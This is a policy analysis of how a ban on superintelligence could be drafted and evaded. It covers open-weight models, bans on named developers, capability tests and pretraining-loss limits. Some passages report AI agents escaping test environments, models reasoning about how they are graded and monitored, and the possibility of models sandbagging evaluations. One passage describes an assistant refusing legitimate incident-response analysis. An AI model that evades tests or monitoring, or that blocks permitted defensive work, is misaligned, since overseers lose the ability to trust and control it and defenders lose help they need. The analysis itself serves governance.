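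A licence requirement for the largest Chinese models could reduce the supply of new open weights more than anything Washington considered, because it would apply before publication and in the country where the developers are based. But the requirement is still only a draft, and a developer could avoid a limit of 2 trillion weights by training a model with 1.9 trillion.

### The case for openness

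People with no commercial interest in open weights can still have good reasons to want them. Competition from open models lowers prices. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model. Most governments, universities and startups will never be able to afford to train a leading model, as Just Security argues, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. With an open model, they can keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model to a local language. They can also be sure of keeping access to it, which Anthropic's customers could not be in June 2026.

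Some safety research requires looking inside a model or retraining it, which researchers outside the leading companies can do only with published weights. AISI warns about the risks of open models but uses them for some of its research. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims about an open model, while the public largely has to trust what developers of closed models report.

Open-weight models can help defenders, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026. Investigators first asked Claude to help analyse the attack, but it refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. They made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open model, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

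Brookings also warns that a few closed companies could gain too much power, including over the rules that govern them. A ban would make this concern more serious. Without one, a newcomer can challenge the leaders by training a better model. If a ban forbade both large training runs and new open releases, the companies ahead when it began would keep the best models, and nobody could legally catch up until methods had improved a great deal. Citizens of countries without such a company would depend on foreign firms and on what those firms' governments allowed. Someone who fears a dictatorship armed with AI as much as an AI that escapes control could reasonably reject such a ban.

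The argument from scrutiny is weaker for open weights than for open-source software. Many people read open-source code, find mistakes and send out corrections. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and a corrected model does not replace the copies that people already have. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi objects that the industry letter takes a safety case that mostly works for open-source software and applies it to weights, where it mostly doesn't work. This objection does not affect the arguments from price, independence and dispersed power.

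Some people even hope that openness would slow the leading AI companies. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, proposes a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Companies would presumably earn less from each model and have less to spend on the next. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Dean W. Ball has worried about the same effect, and replies that free substitutes are little threat to a company as long as customers keep paying for the best abilities. Even if Gold's law slowed the leading companies, it would remove the months in which defenders can use a new model before attackers have an unguarded copy. It also would not cover unreleased models, which companies could keep using for their own research.

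### Rules for release and for hosts

A government that wants to keep most of these benefits could require approval before a developer publishes a model. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, in which developers would release a model's weights only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. A Just Security piece proposes allowing models into the American market only after tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. The tests would apply to both open and closed models, whether Chinese or American. A Tech Policy Press piece calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

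Approval would be fairly easy to add to MIRI's draft, since inspectors already have to approve the larger legal training runs. But they would need stricter tests than for a closed model, including tests without the model's safeguards, because some users will remove them. People will also combine the model with later improvements in tools and post-training methods, so in three years it may do things that no inspector could have measured. Regulators can't undo a wrong approval as they could a wrong refusal, which they can reconsider the next month.

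A fixed ceiling would be more predictable for developers, who could publish any model that scored below a certain level on dangerous abilities. Meta has already applied a rule like this to itself. According to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, Meta judged that one of its models exceeded its "high risk" threshold before safeguards and was unsuitable for open release in its current form. A government could raise the ceiling over time, for example by permitting an ability in open models once defenders had worked for a year with closed models that have it. Under a ban on superintelligence, the ceiling would have to stay below the level at which a model can do AI research by itself, because people could use such a model to restart the progress that the ban had stopped.

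Both approaches accept thezvi's point about American bills that no law can let people publish any model they like and also prevent catastrophes. Both would also have to apply in every country with capable developers. An American rule alone would not affect Chinese releases, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that it would let less safe models take over the world market. This is a strong objection to a national rule but a much weaker one to an agreement that includes China.

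After release, a government can still regulate the companies that run open models for others. Few people own enough hardware to run Kimi K3, so most users would have to rent access from a cloud company. That company could verify users' identities and watch for abuse, much as developers of closed models do. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in the summer of 2026, would require large providers to be able to shut a model down, but it would cover only the copies they host.

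The users who most want to avoid attention are the most likely to run a model themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people who make sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they can run them offline, according to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by FAR.AI. Image generators are small enough to run on a home computer. Duties on hosts therefore work best for the largest models, and each improvement in methods or hardware lets people run some of those without a host.

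### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers could also try to make models that stay safe whoever holds them. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and AISI tested this on models with 6.9 billion weights by filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering did not harm the models' other abilities, and further training on even 300 million tokens of the missing material largely failed to teach it to them. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

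Training on those 300 million tokens takes only about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the rule of thumb from the first section, and sixteen H100s could do that in a quarter of an hour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model resists casual tampering, but much weaker evidence that it would resist a well-equipped attacker. Such an attacker's main difficulty might be finding enough text on the subject.

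Kimi K3 may be an accidental example of the same effect. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, which would have contained little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. That would explain why Kimi K3 is much better at ordinary programming than at breaking into software, although nobody outside Moonshot can confirm it.

Another method is to train a model so that later training can't easily remove its safeguards. In 2024, researchers connected with the Center for AI Safety reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. A team led by Princeton researchers then showed that small changes to the attack could defeat them. Hedlin wants the United States to pay for better methods of both kinds and share them with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

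Even reliable versions would be a poor fit for a ban on superintelligence. A developer can leave out virology and still have a useful product, but supporters of a ban worry about a model's ability to write software, plan long projects and design experiments, which is what customers pay for.

### Whether a ban can leave open weights alone

Supporters of a ban may be able to avoid much of this difficulty. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that governments urgently need to stop frontier development and can do so without banning open weights. In his view, the main danger is recursive self-improvement at the leading companies. He argues that current open models aren't intelligent enough for that and can't work long enough without help, and that smaller developers lack the computing power to try. He also thinks the gap between open models and the leading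 companies' internal ones is probably widening. He discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

He is largely right about the models that exist now, given the earlier estimate that sixteen H100s can support little AI research. A government would also gain little from banning files it can't recall, and leaving them alone might reduce opposition from the companies that signed the industry letter.

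A ban on frontier development would affect open-weight developers even if it never mentioned them. Moonshot and DeepSeek also need large training runs, and a ban that exempted them would let them overtake the closed developers within a year or so. A government could still allow developers to publish models they had trained legally.

The argument also depends on when the ban starts. Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI will probably be more valuable to a leading company than all its human researchers at some point in 2027. If open models keep trailing by four to seven months, one with similar abilities could be public by the middle of 2028. If the ban began after that, anyone could already download an automated researcher. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticizes the AI 2027 forecast because its slowdown scenario leaves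 out what open models are doing, although they may be much more dangerous in a slowdown than in a race.

If a ban began after closed models had reached that level but before open ones had, it would have to forbid companies from publishing the weights of the closed models they already had and require them to protect those weights from theft. A limit on training would not prevent publication or theft, because these models would already be trained.

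Governments could wait longer to regulate new open models within the legal limit, since these would probably take some years to catch up with the closed ones, or less if developers build on open models already released. They could allow publication at first, then require approval as legal models approach the closed ones in capability.

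## Bans keyed to named developers

A ban can also apply to particular developers, whatever they are training. Whether the third premise of the erosion argument holds then depends partly on who else could do the same work, and how soon.

### Lists and definitions

The simplest ban of this kind applies to a list of companies. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names seven defendants, because OpenAI and SpaceX each have two legal entities. The nonprofits argue that five practices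 are unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled on the claims when that report was published, a day after the filing.

An injunction normally binds the defendants, their employees and anyone who knowingly helps them break it. If the nonprofits won, Moonshot, DeepSeek and any unconnected American startup could carry on until someone sued them too. A higher court's ruling that the practices are unlawful would make those later suits easier, but each would still take time.

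Lists also go out of date. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2023 Musk founded the company that became SpaceX's AI business. A 2020 list of leading developers would have missed two of the five companies in the lawsuit.

California's SB 53 uses a definition instead. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also counts the revenue of affiliates, which it defines as companies that control the developer, that the developer controls, or that share an owner with it, so a company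 can't get under the revenue threshold by splitting into small subsidiaries.

SB 53 can cover new companies without anyone having to add them to a list, but it has two gaps that would matter in a ban. Revenue matters only if a developer exceeds the compute threshold, so a company could earn billions from models trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations and have no duties under the law. A startup with $10 billion from investors but no sales would have only the lighter duties, however large its models.

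### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares AI companies to banks. Regulators assess medicines one at a time, because what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. But a bank's carelessness can quickly make a safe financial product risky, and much of the law therefore applies to the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a widely used AI system is more like the financial product than the drug.

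Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A company might guard a new training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might own both a powerful agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has it. Each could look acceptable when tested alone, but the two together would be dangerous.

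A rule about companies can also cover research that a rule about training runs would miss. For example, a company might use a large model to discover a better network design, and then train a small model with that design. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a compute threshold should count the small model as covered because a covered model helped to design it, and what should happen if the small model then invents another design. A law that applies to the company doesn't need to settle these questions, because the same company did all of the work. Such a law could also cover the hundreds of small experiments that a large data centre can run each day without approval under MIRI's thresholds, and the AI agents that design them.

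Under a general duty to protect secrets, the law would also not have to describe dangerous algorithms. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such a description could itself give valuable secrets to foreign adversaries.

Their sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They do not propose a ban, and they leave open what duties those covered should have. They expect drafters would need to revise such a trigger much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the models.

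This is a good reason to use a spending test for supervision, which aims to find the leaders, but a weaker reason to use one for a ban, which has to stop anyone capable of the forbidden work. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler used, $1 billion pays for about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Each year, a company could spend just under $1 billion, half of it on staff, and still afford about 700 times MIRI's compute limit.

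A threshold set in dollars also becomes outdated faster than one set in compute, because chips get cheaper while methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the cost of that capability falls by a factor of about 4.2 a year. A capability that costs $10 billion today would cost $1 billion after 19 months, while the compute it needs would take 25 months to fall tenfold.

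### What the leading companies propose for themselves

The companies' own proposals bind only those that agree to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also outlined legislation that would include audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

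Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on November 30. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

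Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make that commitment. They also want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment. It says the pause came at "a real competitive cost".

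American antitrust law makes it harder for AI companies to agree on shared rules. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which made paid subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this problem because the companies would not have to agree with each other.

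### How long a freeze on the leaders would last

Suppose a ban freezes the leading developer, and the next one is L months behind. If the follower continues at a fraction s of its old speed, it draws level after

L / s months.

At its old speed, a follower six months behind the leader takes six months to reach the leader's current level. It takes twelve months at half that speed, and four if it speeds up by half.

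Estimates from Scher and colleagues put L at about six months if only the United States stops, and at a couple of years if China stops too but nobody enforces the halt elsewhere. Treating these values as the time a halt would last assumes that s is 1. The six-month figure is in line with the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured between open and closed models on hacking tasks. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to cover every country.

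Catching up with the frozen models is only the first stage, because superintelligence may be much further off. Suppose the leader would have reached it D months after the date of the freeze, and the follower used to progress at the leader's speed. The follower now needs (L + D) / s months, so the freeze delays superintelligence by

(L + D) / s − D months.

The table applies this to a capability that the leader would have reached in two years.

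| Who stops | Follower's speed (s) | Months until someone matches the frozen models | Months of delay to the later capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 12 | 36 |
| United States | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| United States | 1.5 | 4 | −4 |
| United States and China | 0.5 | 48 | 72 |
| United States and China | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| United States and China | 1.5 | 16 | 8 |

If American companies are two years from the capability, the speed of Chinese companies matters more than how far behind they are. A freeze on American companies alone could delay the capability by three years if it halved the speed of Chinese ones. If it instead made them 50% faster, they would get there four months sooner than the American companies would have.

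If the leaders slow down instead of freezing, the total delay is the same but spread over a longer period. If they halve their pace while a follower six months behind continues at full speed, the follower catches up after a year. By then the leaders have made six months' progress instead of twelve, so the delay is six months.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make AI systems safer. A six-month lead would not provide that much time unless the followers slowed down too. His plan tries to slow them through talks with China and controls on chip exports.

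### Whether followers would slow down or speed up

A freeze on leading developers might also slow their followers, because followers can copy leaders. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 to train their own, a practice known as distillation. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies reached the models through cloud providers, resellers that hide users' identities, and subscriptions bought in bulk and shared among developers. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy and said it made their development significantly faster and cheaper.

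The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique in AI research. They object to the scale of the copying and to the companies' methods, which broke the American developers' terms of use.

The volume of text does not show how much the Chinese companies gained. A few billion tokens is less than a thousandth of the text used to pre-train a large model. But post-training needs far less text, and the agencies say DeepSeek wanted reasoning ability, which developers mostly add in post-training. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much slower the Chinese companies would have been without learning from American models.

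Even if Chinese companies owe most of their speed to distillation, it would keep helping them catch up long after the leaders had stopped. The frozen models would still be on sale, and a follower could copy nearly all of their abilities. It would run out of better models to copy only when it drew level. If it kept its full speed until then and fell to half speed afterwards, it would still close a six-month gap in six months, but a capability the leaders would have reached in two years would arrive 30 months late. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be an early sign of this slowdown, if Anthropic's filters did keep that skill out of the answers Moonshot copied.

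A government that wanted to slow the developers who are catching up would have to restrict access to the frozen models, and paying customers would lose access too. Checking customers' identities would be less disruptive, but the advisory describes Chinese companies already evading such checks.

Followers also learn from leaders' published papers and from seeing that something is possible, and a freeze would give them less of both. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he thinks a leading company can use its position to spread good safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to do the same. If they are right about the acceleration, stopping the leaders would remove some of the pressure on other developers to race.

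Money and people would tend to move to companies the ban didn't name. Investors who wanted to profit from better models would look for companies that could still build them, and researchers who wanted to keep working on training would leave for the same companies. The frozen companies would need fewer chips for training and could rent out the spare ones, unless the ban prevented it. Customers would switch once another company had a better model.

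In Cotra's rough formula, research speed depends equally on labour and experimental compute. A follower that doubled both its staff and its chips would therefore work twice as fast and close a six-month gap in three months. One that lost three quarters of its chips to export controls would work at half speed and need a year. The formula covers only the improvement of methods, but it suggests that the effect of a ban on named companies would depend heavily on who gets the chips those companies stop using.

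Departing staff can also shorten the gap directly. A researcher who knows which of a hundred ideas worked can save a new employer from testing the other ninety-nine. California generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from joining or founding a rival. Companies can sue over stolen trade secrets, but it is hard to prove that someone used a secret they only remember. Third countries are a couple of years behind the United States and China, and that gap is probably the most vulnerable, because one of them could close much of it by hiring a few dozen experienced people.

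In an ordinary market, many of these moves would benefit the public by spreading knowledge and letting newcomers challenge large companies. A rule that froze only today's leaders would hand their market to the next companies in line, which might be less careful or less open to scrutiny. The leaders could reasonably call that unfair, and they would have a strong motive to lobby for repeal once a competitor overtook them.

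### Definitions that bring in new entrants

Drafters can reduce these problems by writing a definition that new developers meet before they catch up. SB 53's revenue test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a startup that began selling a model in January 2027 and had earned $500 million by March would not count as large until January 2028. That nine-month delay is longer than the gap between the leading American and Chinese developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test is quicker because it includes planned spending, though it depends on companies being honest about their plans.

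A ban would also be harder to avoid if it covered any developer that met at least one of several tests, an option Ball and Ramakrishnan mention. The tests might be planned spending above a certain amount, control of more than a certain number of chips, or a model close in capability to the frozen ones. The startup with $10 billion and no revenue would then meet the spending test, and a company with unusually efficient methods might meet only the capability test.

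Regulators would still have to find these developers. A company that needs thousands of chips has to buy or rent them, so chip sellers and cloud companies could report their large customers. MIRI's proposed register of clusters above 16 H100s would also help regulators find them.

It is harder to cover people who leave a named developer. The law could extend a frozen company's duties to any business that buys its research team or its weights, but that would not cover a new company whose founders all resigned from a frozen one. Drafters could also cover any company with enough staff who had recently worked on training models elsewhere. That would penalise people for their previous jobs and discourage companies from hiring them, including for safety research.

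Setting the level of the spending test is also difficult. At 2024 rental prices, 10^24 FLOP cost about $700,000, so a test that matched MIRI's compute limit would cover many universities and mid-sized firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording would exempt most of them, because it covers only work aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks. A hospital that trains a program to read scans would be exempt, but a small company fine-tuning a general-purpose model for lawyers might be covered and would need legal advice to find out.

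Definitions can also become outdated, though more slowly than lists. California's technology department has to review the definitions in SB 53 every year and recommend changes, but the legislature would then have to pass them. If a ban had to protect a six-month lead, a regulator would need the power to change the numbers in the definitions itself.

No American definition can bind a Chinese company that stays in China. Congress could apply the rule to any developer that sells to Americans or uses American chips, which would give companies that want foreign customers a reason to comply. The rule would have little effect on a laboratory that a government funds for its own use.

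## Bans keyed to what a model can do

A ban based on what a model can do applies no matter how little compute was used to train it, so better algorithms do not weaken it the way they weaken a compute threshold. But regulators or developers must find out what a model can do early enough for the answer to be useful.

### What the Sanders–Casar bill forbids

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and he and Casar unveiled the bill itself on September 23. Its definition of superintelligence changed between those dates. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, originally defined superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. A system also qualified if it could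 plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 23, one test in the proposed ban was whether a system beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The alternative test now included humanity's destruction as well as its disempowerment.

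Dropping the word "match" narrowed the definition considerably. Axios reported that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the ban, and that Brockman said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. That term usually means AI about as capable as a person. If Brockman was right, the early definition arguably covered a product already on sale, while the later one requires a more capable system.

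Even the later definition sets a lower bar than substantially exceeding humans at all cognitive tasks. It also leaves officials and courts to settle questions such as whether to compare the model with an average person or an expert, and what counts as a domain. Because models are much better at some tasks than others, a list of domains weighted towards mathematics and programming would make a model illegal much sooner than a list weighted towards management and teaching.

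In addition to the definition, the bill would immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, Stan reports, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

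These early checks therefore depend on a compute threshold, which better methods erode. If the efficiency factor g is 3 and the department takes two years to set up, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take only 1.1 × 10^25 by then, which is almost low enough to escape the pause.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three examples: the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which would be much milder than a ban. Existing models arguably have some of these characteristics. Chatbots sometimes mislead their users, and a coding agent can edit the software that runs it. A ban on precursors could therefore prohibit much of what companies now sell, whereas officials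 could use a watch list to decide which models to examine first.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The early summary compares this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons and adds a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also punish attempts, so prosecutors could act before a superintelligence existed.

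### An open model that someone else improves

Suppose a developer publishes a model that beats people in a third of all domains. Two years later, someone else post-trains a copy with a new technique, and the result beats people in most domains. The second developer has clearly developed a superintelligence. Whether the original developer is also responsible depends on the phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which appeared in the early summary but not in press accounts of the September 23 bill.

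If the phrase applies, a publisher has to consider what others could do with the model. But the summary gives no measure of "easily", and better methods make modification easier. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's large gain in mathematics would take sixteen H100s about 15 months. If methods for such training improved threefold a year, it would take five months after one year and less than two months after two. A model could thus be legal when its developer published it and meet the definition of superintelligence two years later without any change to the file, which would make every downloaded copy illegal.

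Without the phrase, a developer could publish a model just short of the limit, and only the people who pushed copies past it would be responsible. Prosecutors would have to find each of them. The proposed department would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, but only of the copies it found.

Drafters could keep the phrase and define it. For example, they could forbid publishing a model if methods known on the release date could bring it over the limit with less than 10^23 FLOP of further training, the cap in MIRI's draft. Inspectors could check this by doing the training themselves. Publishers would then know what the law required, though the rule would not cover methods invented later.

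### A small run with a new method

Suppose a startup trains a model with 10^23 FLOP, which takes sixteen H100s about ten weeks, and a new method makes the model better than people at most tasks. The bill's definition covers the model, but the run is far too small for the pause or the charter to apply, so the startup doesn't file a plan and officials don't test the model. The founders are the first to find out that the model is illegal, after they have already built it.

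If a conviction required intent, the founders could say that they had not expected the result. If it did not, researchers could go to prison for a result they had not expected, and honest founders would have a strong reason to keep quiet. A legislator could reduce the fear of prison by protecting anyone who stopped work and reported the model at once.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 2938, is easier to apply because it requires less. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, and the bill expressly counts an open-source release as deployment.

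S. 2938 also treats anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered system as a developer. The stranger in the earlier example would therefore have duties of their own if the published model was above the compute threshold, but the startup would have none. For a covered developer, prosecutors would have to prove only that it had not taken part, which is much simpler than proving that a model exceeds humans in most domains. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer who cooperated could deploy it regardless of the results.

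Hawley's bill would require the energy secretary to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that includes ways to account for improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and to update the plan every year. But Congress would have to act on the plan, and the programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If g is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4.6 × 10^22 after those seven years.

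### What tests can miss

With most products, a regulator can test a finished sample and destroy it if it fails. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that building even one superintelligent model to test could cause a disaster. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, and they were much weaker than the systems the bill is meant to prevent.

Even a safe test can underestimate a model if the inspector allows it too little inference compute. Nobody can directly test whether a model could destroy humanity, so inspectors would have to combine results on narrower skills and guess at the rest.

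Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI studied the reasoning of o3 and its newer models during reinforcement learning aimed at improving their capabilities. Over some of that training, the models reasoned more about how a scenario was graded, rewarded or overseen, both in tests of capability and alignment and in games. OpenAI calls this "metagaming". It considers metagaming not harmful in itself, but says a model would need it to get around monitoring.

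A model that recognised a test could deliberately do badly if it expected a high score to lead to its destruction. OpenAI's result suggests that the kind of training that now produces many of the gains in ability is also making models more able to do this, though it does not show that they do.

A ban would also give developers a reason to want low test scores. Companies normally want high scores because they attract customers. If a high score could bring a prison sentence, a company might choose weak tools for the test or train the model to fail certain tasks. Inspectors could counter both tactics by training a copy of the model on similar tasks to bring out hidden abilities, but they would need the weights and enough chips.

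### Pretraining loss as an earlier signal

Pretraining loss gives some warning before the finished model exists. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Developers average this over n tokens of text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/n) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(pₙ)].

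Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Developers can watch the loss throughout a training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that scaling laws roughly predict a run's results from the resources put into it, so governments can prepare. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can help forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

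The main attraction of basing a ban on loss is that better pre-training methods do not loosen the limit. Someone who finds a way to reach a loss of 0.69 with a tenth of the compute must still stop there. A regulator would not have to estimate g or keep lowering the limit to match it.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss record to argue for limits like this. He proposed that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects transformative new abilities when the loss on OpenAI's test falls to between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He does not know what those abilities will be, and he also expects models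 to become more aware of evaluations.

Little time may be left to agree on a limit in that range. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for the period since February 2026, OpenAI's loss would pass through the whole range in about seven weeks. At the earlier pace, that would have taken eleven months.

Pachocki acknowledged four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, summarise. Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss does not correspond to any particular danger, it leaves out progress after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go. (Some of what people write is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero.)

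The first problem is probably the easiest to solve. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 84. One splits the passage into 120 tokens, for an average loss of 0.70 per token, and the other splits it into 140, for an average of 0.60. The second model looks much better only because it uses shorter tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on loss per token would unfairly make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Regulators could instead divide the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared text for testing every company's models.

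### Why Kaplan wants more than loss

Kaplan replied in December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and listing three drawbacks of a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes them in detail. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so a falling limit could stop a weaker model before a stronger one. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's capability index, 137 to 149.

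Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress such a limit would allow. Ivanov measured the loss of the base model behind each of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared it with the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Among models whose base models had equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of that progress would have been possible with loss held constant.

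On these figures, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. A capability 40 points away would arrive after 5.8 years instead of 3. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models, or if a cap pushed every company to concentrate on later training. The delay would probably be shorter in that case.

His estimate also suggests how much others could improve an open-weight model after its release. If the trend continued, three years of better post-training would improve the same base model by about 21 points, which equals about a year and a half of progress by the best open models at their recent pace. A developer who released a model ten points below a legal limit would have no good reason to be confident that it would stay below it.

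Kaplan's second objection is that developers can easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company could make subtler changes to its data or its way of dividing text into tokens. It might also train its models to predict several tokens at once, and it would be unclear whether that was cheating or ordinary research. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to recover abilities the company had hidden. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

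The third objection is that a cap on pre-training would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore make the permitted models more dangerous at a given level of ability.

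Companies could also stockpile better pre-training methods under a limit, as they could before a ban expired. Larsen and colleagues point out that others might steal these methods. They also think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build more capable systems despite the limit. They still support Pachocki's idea because a temporary delay is better than none and the companies could improve the standard later.

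### Combining several measures

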